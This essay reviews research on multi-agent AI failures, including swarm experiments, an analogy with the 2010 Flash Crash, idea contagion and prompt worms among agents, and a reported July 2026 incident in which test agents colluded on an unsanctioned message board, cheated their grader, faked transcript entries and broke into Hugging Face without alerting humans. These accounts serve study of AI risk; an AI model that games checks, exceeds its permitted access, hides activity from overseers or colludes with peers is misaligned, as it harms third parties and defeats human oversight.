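### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic tested newer models on a task where agents could talk as much as they liked. Swarms of 10 to 80 Claude agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, which is a proposal to add its code to the shared version. Merging the request adds the code.

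In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively, but closed few of them. The requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them. The share they merged fell steeply as the swarms grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs.

By that measure, the newer models had outgrown the problem. But Anthropic also measured how much agents worked on the same files. Its code-sharing score averages other agents' share of each file, giving more weight to files that the agent mostly wrote itself. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another, and other agents wrote the rest, it scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that never touches anyone else's files scores zero. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview scored low because they avoided clashes by hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its requests while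 sharing a relatively large amount of code.

Keeping to separate files isn't necessarily a failure, since good human teams also divide a program so that people rarely edit the same part. The division works if the parts fit together, but we can't judge that from this experiment because every swarm produced a bad game. Anthropic partly blames the models' poor taste. Assigning roles to the agents, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

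The swarms give some support to Hammond and colleagues' forecast, since newer models clashed less, but they are weaker evidence that greater capability was the reason. Sonnet 5 belongs to a cheaper line of models than Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, yet it shared work better, so its training may have mattered more than its general ability. Results from other developers' models are also uneven. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports that most language models scored about 6% whether the task was easy or hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, but among models with downloadable weights, larger ones didn't reliably beat smaller ones.

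Agents have less trouble when their tasks barely overlap. Anthropic also had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, and a swarm of Mythos Preview agents found 266. Anthropic had told a comparison group of independent agents to search the core code, and about half of the swarm's flaws were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods found about the same number of flaws for the same amount of computation, so coordination did no harm there but didn't clearly help.

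### Why teams fail

The best-known study of failing agent teams, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, is now somewhat dated. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined seven popular frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. About 44% of the failures came from the design of the system, 32% from breakdowns between agents and 24% from poor checking of the work. Only the 32% clearly involve interaction, because an agent working alone can also ignore its instructions or approve a wrong answer.

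Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models won't be enough to fix these teams. Redesigning the teams improved results by up to 15.6%, but a better model might have helped too. Their models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same 14 failure types to three newer models, and the most accurate, Gemini 3 Flash, also had the fewest failures.

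Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, studied more recent agents, including some built on Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6. In more than 2,500 runs, each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had files that the others couldn't see. Even in tasks where everyone's interests matched, lead agents with a full list of colleagues often contacted nobody. This depended mostly on whether the task named a document that a colleague held. One agent reported that an expert's report was "not provided", although a colleague it had never contacted had the file. Another said it couldn't reach the web because its browser tool was off, when it could have fetched pages with a script.

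These agents asked a colleague for a file when the task pointed them towards it, so the problem is propensity rather than ability. Shekkizhar and colleagues claim only that these failures occur, not how often. Their work therefore refutes the idea that current models have outgrown the failures, but it can't show whether they are becoming less common. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) catalogues discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show whether the same habits are just as common in discussions that reached the right answer.

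### Facts that nobody mentions

Psychologists have used the hidden-profile task to study a related failure in people since the 1980s. Everyone in a group knows some facts that favour a wrong choice, and each member also knows something the others don't. The right choice becomes clear only when they combine their private facts.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose a place of refuge. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out West City, but together they mean that the bridge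 will flood. The other two agents have a similar pair of clues about the tunnel to East Town. The right choice is therefore North Hill, which people can still reach by its driveway.

Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, though a single agent with all the facts usually succeeded. Stronger models weren't reliably better. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro agents reached 67%, but the GPT-5 models did little better than the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Human groups also struggled, reaching 38.5% on three of the tasks, compared with 23.3% for GPT-4.1 on the same three.

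Anthropic's results are more encouraging, at least for one model. Anthropic asked groups of four Claude agents to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and ran 400 episodes per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Chance is 50%, so the shared facts had misled most of those groups, and discussion hadn't corrected the mistake.

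Anthropic concludes that performance on this task rises with intelligence. The jump to 85% fits that conclusion, but it comes from a single model, Mythos 5, which may have been trained differently. Mythos 5 may also have recognised the puzzle. The shared facts always favour the wrong option, and the task is well known in psychology, so a model could score well just by voting against the apparent favourite. Anthropic could check this by mixing in episodes where the shared facts favour the right option.

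Older models can also do well with a structured discussion. Li and colleagues had each agent share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, the agents summarised the evidence and voted. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used software that chose, after each message, whether to challenge the leading answer, clear up a disagreement, ask for new evidence or bring in an agent that had said little.

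| Model | Correct after ordinary discussion | Correct after organised discussion | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4% | 80% | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 73% | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4% | 74% | Li and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 43% | 100% | Babu and colleagues |
| Average of 12 models | 26% | 83% | Babu and colleagues |

These models could evidently combine the facts once they were shared. But telling GPT-4.1 agents to share everything they knew raised their score only to 47%. How often deployed agents fail this way may therefore depend as much on who sets up the group as on which model it uses.

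Without such organisation, adding agents can make things worse. In Li and colleagues' tests of GPT-4.1, discussion improved accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. The gain didn't shrink steadily as groups grew, and groups of different sizes had different tasks. But *Silo-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern in teams of up to 50, where agents gathered the information they needed but failed to put it together.

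### One liar among four scouts

To solve a hidden-profile task, agents sometimes have to believe one colleague who disagrees with everybody else, which is risky if that colleague is lying. Anthropic tested this risk by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. The agent relied on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which told important lies at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted what honest scouts had said.

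As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better in every scenario Anthropic tried. This is some of the clearest evidence that a failure shrinks as models improve.

The scripted liar was fairly easy to catch, though. A cleverer one would lie only about things that no other scout could see, so the agent would have no contradiction to notice and would have to check the claim directly. In all their runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent that fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim, but they didn't test Mythos 5.

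Anthropic warns that making agents more suspicious in general would protect them from liars but make them worse at hidden-profile tasks. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other.

### When agents keep information back

Some agents withhold information even when they lose nothing by sharing it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten agents tasks that required information held by the others. Senders kept a copy of whatever they sent, and every agent had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. Groups of o3, a strong OpenAI model from 2025, completed 17% of the tasks that perfect play would allow, while groups of the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

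Lack of skill doesn't explain o3's result, because its score rose to 95% when software answered every request automatically. In its written reasoning, o3 often treated information as something to trade, and in one case called a piece of it "a great bargaining chip". Giving agents a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece they shared almost tripled o3's output, while clearer instructions helped less. These agents were given the same goal, but they behaved more like agents in conflict.

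Yadav and colleagues found no relation between capability and performance, but they tested only eight models, too few to detect a relation unless it was very strong. Their measure of willingness to share is also imperfect. When software made all the requests, o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17%, although a willing agent should have benefited. The large number of requests may have overwhelmed o3-mini even if it was willing to share.

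A better model may not help at all when an agent gains by keeping information private. Suppose a seller's agent will accept any price above $50 for a machine. The buyer's agent will pay up to either $60 or $100, with equal probability, and only it knows which. If the seller's agent asks for $60, it always makes a sale and gains $10. If it asks for $100, it makes a sale half the time and gains $50, for an average of $25. A perfectly rational seller's agent therefore asks for $100. Half the time there is no sale, although both sides would have gained from a price of $55. The buyer's agent can't fix this by saying that its limit is $60, because an agent with a limit of $100 would say the same.

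Hammond and colleagues think general advances in AI may not solve such problems, because the problems come from incentives rather than a lack of ability. The causes are harder to separate in actual negotiations. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' contract talks, 73 of 175 valid agreements left possible gains unclaimed. But some agents revealed the limits they were supposed to keep secret, so secrecy can't explain all of the loss.

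### Tracking the trend

So far, the failures that have shrunk most clearly with better models are those an agent can fix using information it already has, such as a clash between two pull requests or a contradiction between two reports. Agents built on recent models still often fail to seek information they lack, such as a colleague's file or confirmation of a claim. Mythos 5's hidden-profile score is the best reason to think this could change. Better models will help much less when agents have to match an arbitrary convention without communicating, or when keeping secrets is advantageous.

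To measure the trend properly, researchers should run the same tests on each new model from several developers. Anthropic's game-building swarms didn't include Mythos 5, so nobody knows whether the model that was best at pooling facts is also good at sharing code. Researchers should also repeat the driving experiment with current models, adding the missing control pair and letting some pairs exchange one message. If Hammond and colleagues are right about communication, a single message should prevent most of the failures, while silent pairs with opposite rules should still block the ambulance.

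Records from real deployments would be more useful still. A company could record how many tasks required one agent to get a fact from another, the share in which it never asked, and what those mistakes cost. If that share fell with each new model while the company set up its teams in the same way, models would be outgrowing these failures. If it fell only after the company introduced organised discussion, companies that skipped this step would still be at risk, however good their models were.

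## Network effects and unstable dynamics: what can the 2010 Flash Crash show?

A group can also fail when every agent does its own job properly. Hammond and colleagues include this danger under two of their risk factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics. Their best-known example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about 20 minutes. They acknowledge that researchers have mostly studied unstable dynamics in small, abstract games with simple algorithms. The case for expecting such dynamics among language-model agents therefore relies heavily on the analogy with the Flash Crash.

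### How a $2 shock becomes a $12 fall

Suppose five trading programs hold shares that cost $100 each. Each program sells when the price drops below its limit, and the limits are $99, $97, $95, $93 and $91. Each sale lowers the price by $2. Bad news lowers the price to $98, so the program with the $99 limit sells. That lowers the price to $96, so the program with the $97 limit sells too, and so on until all five have sold and a share costs $88.

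This is a feedback loop, because a falling price causes sales, which lower the price further. It is also a cascade, because the selling spreads from one program to the next. Four of the five programs sold only because another program had sold, so $8 of the $12 fall is an interaction effect.

Now suppose all five limits are $99. The programs all sell as soon as the news arrives, and the price again ends at $88. This is a correlated failure. No program had to react to another, because they all had the same rule and saw the same news.

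Small changes can stop the cascade. If the program with the $97 limit waits for a human decision, the price stays at $96 and there are no more sales. If there are more buyers, so that each sale moves the price by only $1, the price stops falling at $97.

### What happened on 6 May 2010

Staff at the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators responsible for futures and shares, wrote the official account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. It starts with a market already short of buyers because of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

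At 2:32 a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They avoid holding many for long, so they soon began to sell. This added to the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program's target for the next minute would be 900. If the fast traders also passed another 20,000 among themselves in that first minute, the target would be 2,700, although no new buyer had appeared.

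The E-mini fell about 3% in four minutes. Then, in 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, and the price dropped another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

Meanwhile, the fall had spread to the stock market, because some traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares at the same time. The sudden drop triggered automatic pauses in many firms' trading systems. People at those firms then had to decide whether the data were correct and whether to keep trading, and a significant number withdrew completely. With hardly any real buyers left, some trades went through at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, as low as a penny or as high as $100,000 a share.

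### What caused it?

Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The fund's program, the obvious candidate, can't be the whole explanation, because it sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 in the six minutes after it, while prices were rising.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of that day and the three days before, and picked out the 16 most active high-frequency trading accounts from more than 15,000 accounts. As prices fell, these high-frequency traders responded to price changes much as they had on the earlier days. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000, but they sold about 2,000 shortly before the pause, as the price fell sharply. By contrast, slower traders who also bought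 and sold throughout the day changed their behaviour.

This is probably the most useful finding for anyone worried about groups of agents. A tester who watched one of the fast programs on an ordinary day would have seen roughly what it did during the crash, and would have had little reason to fail it. The fast traders may still have made the crash worse, but Kirilenko and colleagues avoid causal claims because prices and trades affect each other. The official account drew partly on an early version of their work, so the two are not independent.

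In 2015 US authorities named another suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, and accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders without intending to trade, in order to mislead others. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that these orders caused the crash, because orders so far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They find the official account consistent with the data, but they also note that reports of trades in a major share fund began to arrive late just as the crash started. Prices recovered immediately after the system began to label those reports as late, but this was also shortly after the five-second pause. The delays might have frightened traders away, or heavy trading might have slowed the reports.

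CME Group, which ran the futures market, wrote that E-mini trading stayed orderly while the stock market was in crisis. It had an obvious interest in saying so, and its claim is hard to reconcile with the official figures, which show offers to buy falling below 1% of their morning level.

Nobody can rerun the day, and Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts don't have the code of the programs involved. The nearest thing to a control is an earlier sale by the same fund. The fund took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts that time, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, and there was no comparable crash. But 6 May was an unusually bad day to sell. Interaction among the programs probably made the fall much worse, but the evidence doesn't show how much worse.

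### Would agents behave like trading programs?

The Flash Crash shows that fast, connected programs can do damage that none of their owners intended. As with the German petrol stations, real money was at stake, but the software was much simpler than a language model.

| Feature | Trading programs in 2010 | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thousands of trades in seconds | Slower to reason, but able to write fast scripts |
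| Coupling | Shared prices, and traders who linked futures to shares | Messages, shared files and shared computers |
| Similar strategies | Similar risk limits and automatic pauses | Often the same model |
| Surprises | Fixed rules | Able to reconsider, but may follow orders literally |
| Communication | Orders and prices | Able to explain, negotiate or mislead |
| Stopping | Preset pauses, then a human decision | Able to stop and ask, but may not |

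Similarity may be a bigger problem for agents than it was for the trading programs. Hammond and colleagues warn that agents that seem diverse could all act at the same time if they rely on a few models for their decisions.

The best reason to doubt the analogy is that AI agents can reconsider. An agent told to sell 9% of the volume might notice that prices were collapsing and ask whether its owner still wanted to sell. But Anthropic warns that agents may take an instruction literally and ignore limits that any sensible person would assume. Agents can also write a script and leave it to run, which removes the chance to reconsider. Anthropic's agents used such scripts when they flooded a shared system with job requests, and the scripts followed fixed rules, much like the programs of 2010.

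It isn't always safe for agents to stop and ask their owners, either. In 2010 each firm's automatic pause was sensible on its own, but when many firms paused together, sellers were left without buyers. The futures exchange's pause, by contrast, stopped everyone at once and gave buyers time to return. If thousands of purchasing agents stopped to ask about the same odd price, the suppliers that depended on them could lose a day's orders.

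Markets also have a source of stability that many agent networks lack. When a share falls far below its value, bargain hunters buy it and push the price back up. Nobody profits in the same way from correcting a false summary that is passing from agent to agent.

### What the safeguards suggest about the risk

The lasting damage was small compared with the fall. Hammond and colleagues put the temporary loss at about $1 trillion, but the main indices closed only about 3% down on the day, above their level just before the crash. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. They did not cancel trades closer to the earlier price, so a person who sold at half price got nothing back.

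Regulators soon added a safeguard that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Applying the rule doesn't require understanding the programs or knowing why the price moved. If a measure this crude works, the risk may be manageable even while its causes are in dispute.

Later events give limited evidence on whether the new rule works. The market for US government bonds had a flash event in October 2014, and Fortune (2015) reports that the official investigation found an unusual amount of trading by firms with themselves. Flash events therefore didn't end in 2010, but this one doesn't test the rule, which covered shares, not bonds. Traders told Daily Maverick (2019) that people usually halt loops between trading programs within minutes and that such loops rarely last for weeks. A quiet period wouldn't prove much either, because an unsafe system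 can work many times before it fails, as Challenger did on nine flights.

The safeguards also depend on an exchange that sees every trade and can stop or cancel it. A company that runs a job queue or a code repository could similarly limit how often each agent acts. But nobody can pause all the agents that email one another across the internet, and a trade is easier to reverse than a document leak. What happened in the market is therefore reassuring mainly for agents that share a platform with a capable operator.

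### False stories and contagious ideas

Hammond and colleagues ran an experiment on how errors spread. They took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles, such as a humorous version or one for teenagers, and answered the questions from the latest version. Correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Losing about 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step would be enough to produce this drop.

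The title of this case study says that AI networks can spread "falsities and bias", but the test can't distinguish a false detail from a missing one. A humorous rewrite that leaves out a date would lose a point without misleading anyone. The experiment also doesn't isolate an interaction effect, because one model rewriting its own text eight times would probably lose just as much. It does show what can happen when no rewriter in the chain checks the original article. Giving each rewriter that article as well would show how much of the loss checking it could prevent.

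People can also spread errors among agents on purpose. In 2024 Lee and Tiwari showed that a malicious text prompt could make each agent that read it forward the prompt to others, much like a computer worm. Hammond and colleagues report that another team simulated up to a million agents that year and used a single image to spread harmful instructions among them. Both studies used models that are now old, so their results are mostly of historical interest.

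*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and a less mechanical kind of spread, in which one agent persuades others to adopt an idea and pass it on. Six agents worked together on a coding project, and one had secret instructions to spread an idea by private message. Some ideas were harmless, such as a love of whales, and others harmful, such as AI supremacy over humans. The researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite the instructions and kept the versions that spread the idea best. They counted an agent as converted if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end.

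The AI-supremacy message converted agents built on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but none built on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas spread more widely. Converted agents often discussed isolating or "purging" those that hadn't joined, but they rarely took seriously harmful actions. Few agents converted when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to persuade the rest.

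In a second experiment, pairs of agents met briefly and then lost their memory of the conversation, so an idea could survive only in their files. Papadopoulos and colleagues reason that an idea will tend to spread exponentially if each convert meets more than 1/p other agents, where p is the chance of conversion at each meeting. Each convert would have to meet more than five agents if p is 20%, and more than 100 if a safeguard cuts p to 1%.

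The distortion that ruined the news articles also weakened the harmful ideas here. One message about American dominance kept spreading, but it lost most of its political content and became advice about the computer systems that the agents ran on. Some of the evolved messages avoided this distortion because they included an instruction for each reader to copy them word for word.

Adding a brief warning about such ideas to an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the threat is real but currently limited, though larger networks would give stronger versions more chances to evolve. For now, this is good evidence that one bad message could not easily take over a large population of agents, at least where developers add the warning.

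A warning may be less useful when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that ordinary agents picked up anti-social traits after playing competitive games, especially against malicious opponents. Repeating the agents' original instructions often made the problem worse, but reinforcing the model's existing traits worked. An agent that can recognise and reject a manifesto may still not notice that it is gradually copying its opponents or peers. Some of OpenAI's agents apparently copied their peers in this way before the Hugging Face break-in.

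### When many agents make the same choice

Agents can fail together without influencing one another. Anthropic gives other examples besides the 18 of 30 agents that gave a code branch the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was told to build something impressive, over half chose either a program that draws realistic light or a compiler that can translate its own code. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

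Agents that behave alike do little harm when they choose the same branch name, but they could do more when resources are scarce. Anthropic's example is the flooded job system, which in one run accepted only about one request in 20,000. Sameness may not be the main cause, though, because a varied group of agents could also flood the system if each gained by asking more often. Repeating the experiment with models from several developers would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

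Although Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, it still expects many agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. The share example suggests that a little variety may not be enough. Suppose three of the five programs are copies with a limit of $99, while the others have limits of $93 and $91. After the news, the three copies sell and take the price from $98 to $92, which sets off the other two. If the other two had limits of $85, the fall would end at $92. The outcome depends on whether the other agents are different enough from the copies not to sell when the copies all sell at once.

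### What would settle whether the analogy holds

Researchers could put language-model agents in a simulated futures market with the conditions of May 2010, including the order to sell 9% of the volume. They would first check that fixed-rule programs reproduce the crash, then replace those programs with agents that decide on each trade and, in a separate version, with agents that can write their own trading scripts. If the agents that decide on each trade stop selling and ask their owners, the Flash Crash analogy exaggerates the danger for such agents. If the market crashes as often with script-writing agents as with fixed-rule programs, the ability to reconsider offers little protection in practice.

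Researchers could use the same market to distinguish cascades from correlated failures. In one version, the agents' trades would move the price. In the other, each agent would see recorded prices from an earlier crash, which its trades couldn't change. If agents sold in the live market but held steady when they saw only the initial shock, their reactions to one another would be the cause of the selling. If they all sold straight after the shock in both versions, shared habits would be enough to explain it. Researchers should repeat both versions with all agents running the same model, with most running it, and with models from five developers.

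Service outages could provide evidence from real use. When a popular service comes back online, thousands of agents may try to reconnect at once and overload it again. To prevent this, engineers often make ordinary software wait a random time before reconnecting. Cloud companies could measure how closely agents' attempts cluster in time, whether agents that share a model cluster more, and whether the rush prolongs the outage. If agents spread out their attempts or wait for instructions, they are safer than the programs of 2010 in at least this respect. If they repeatedly bring the service down, the analogy with the Flash Crash holds outside the laboratory, and operators will need something like the exchange's five-second pause.

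## Observed incidents: what did agents do outside planned experiments?

In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. This is the best-documented case so far of agents working together against people's wishes, and it is most relevant to multi-agent security, one of Hammond and colleagues' seven risk factors.

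The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did the work with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own technical report at the same time.

### How a request for help became an attack

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to run ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of them later attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of those agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

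An agent passed its task by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw the agent had to use couldn't lead to the flag. Late on 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these tasks worked out that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

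The agents soon turned from solving their tasks to cheating. Within hours they could produce the right flag for any task, but they believed a grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had no such grader, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked.

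On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next morning the same agent made a Hugging Face server return private data, and hundreds of other agents dropped their projects to join in. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until 20 July.

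### Coordinators, recruiters and volunteers

The agent that started the message board handed over its notes to a newcomer with the same task, because the newcomer had much more of its budget left. The newcomer became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. METR picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. During the attack, other agents took over this role and assigned their peers to separate "lanes".

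The agents invented rules as they needed them. They named an owner for shared resources, and any agent could post a "hold" or a "veto" to stop a risky step. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. Although the agents colluded against their developer, these rules didn't always prevent miscoordination among them. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a proposal and then went ahead, and another reacted furiously when it found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold.

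Some agents risked their own tasks to gather information for the others. If an experiment crashed an agent's own run, the agent would fail its task and only its peers could use the result. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One agent received permission for an experiment on condition that it accepted "permadeath". Another never reported back after trying something a peer had urged it to try, and the others then warned everyone not to repeat the test.

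Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose by volunteering, though it looks like self-sacrifice and some agents called it altruistic. These volunteers had already seen a flag they weren't supposed to have, so they expected the imaginary grader to fail them anyway. One agent with a very large budget left reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another removed its experiment minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk to its task too high.

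### Why so many joined

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them soon took part, though some may have done so only briefly. Counting other agents changes this share greatly. In the table, "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000.

| Agents counted | Number | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|---|
| All those launched | at least 20,000 | at most 3.5% |
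| Those that used the message board | about 1,200 | about 58% |
| Those on the board for at least four hours beforehand | 533 | over 90% |

The 533 agents were a highly selected group. Most had an impossible task, had looked for a way round it, and had then spent hours on a forbidden channel where the main subject was cheating. The 90% figure is good evidence that an attack can spread through a group like this within hours, but much weaker evidence about groups of agents doing ordinary work.

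METR had AI agents label why each of 100 agents joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. According to the labels, 97 joined to get access to the grader or information about it, and 89 to get solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 joined because they were following an assignment, and 21 to help their peers or the group. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, the agents joined mostly because they had the same goal, and loyalty and obedience mattered less than the talk of a "collective" suggests.

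The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Occasionally, one agent's ethical objection also stopped another. When an agent asked the message board for permission to email the owner of a dataset from a hacked account, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if it had authority over the agents.

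### What the investigators could and couldn't see

The evidence is unusually direct because METR's team had about 1,300 raw transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to match each one to an agent in their collection. They succeeded for 99.

That check mattered because the transcripts the investigators had worked with on their first two visits contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had selected those transcripts, about 285 in all, by searching for signs of the intrusion. It then supplied a much fuller set. If the investigation had ended a week earlier, it would have missed most of what the agents did, even though nobody was trying to hide it.

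Six days on site was too little time to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, so METR left most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR warns that its analysis agents may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attackers were, and it can't rule out that they lied. This problem is unlikely to have affected the message count much. The number of attackers is more vulnerable to it because a model decided which agents qualified, and the accounts of motives are the most vulnerable.

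The agents had also faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the fakes that METR found were small, obvious tests, but better ones would have been harder to find. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts can be true only if METR was reading different logs, and neither report explains whether it was.

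OpenAI also set the investigation's dates and excluded the questions of how training had produced the behaviour and whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere. It could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed 30 verbatim quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR states that, apart from cases it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no fee, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some drafting decisions.

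METR's investigation had no comparison group, which is its most important gap for this subject. It covered only agents that had used the message board. Thousands of others worked on the same test without it, and some of them must also have had impossible tasks. Nobody has published what those agents did, so the investigation can't show whether contact made agents behave worse.

### Was it a freak event?

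OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required three things at once: impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages from peers that drew agents away from their goals. Its evidence for the impossible tasks is good. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Per task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the others.

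An impossible task doesn't explain why an agent would look for allies. OpenAI says its agents learned to do this in training, where it teaches models to work with other agents through an official tool. In rare cases, agents in training had improvised their own channels without the tool, and the training then reinforced this behavior. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown gives a similar account in Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. He says models now sometimes train alongside other agents, with tools for messaging each other, and are encouraged to achieve goals together.

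Training for teamwork contributed to the agents' cooperation, and models without it might never have formed such a group. This is only slightly reassuring, because companies have good commercial reasons to train models this way. Understanding AI connects the same approach to the 10,000 OpenAI agents that solved a famous mathematical problem two months later.

The claim that the event was rare is harder to accept. OpenAI itself reports that agents were leaving one another messages in May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and decided that they didn't need to stop it. *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) criticises OpenAI for missing two months of activity on its own systems, in something close to English. It also describes the agents as having a group identity and a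 hierarchy based on merit. Calling the hierarchy merit-based seems too generous, since the main coordinator owed its position partly to its large budget.

A second group of agents further weakens the outlier theory. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts that agents left on an obscure German-language wiki, mostly in June. The agents had to answer questions from the web under time pressure, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. If these were OpenAI's agents, then OpenAI's agents have coordinated without permission on a routine research task as well as on a hacking test full of impossible problems. The evidence that they were OpenAI's is strong but indirect. The agents gave themselves names like "OpenAIResearcher", and nearly all the edits came from the cloud service that OpenAI uses, but outsiders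 can't read the agents' reasoning. The reports by OpenAI and METR don't explicitly mention the wiki.

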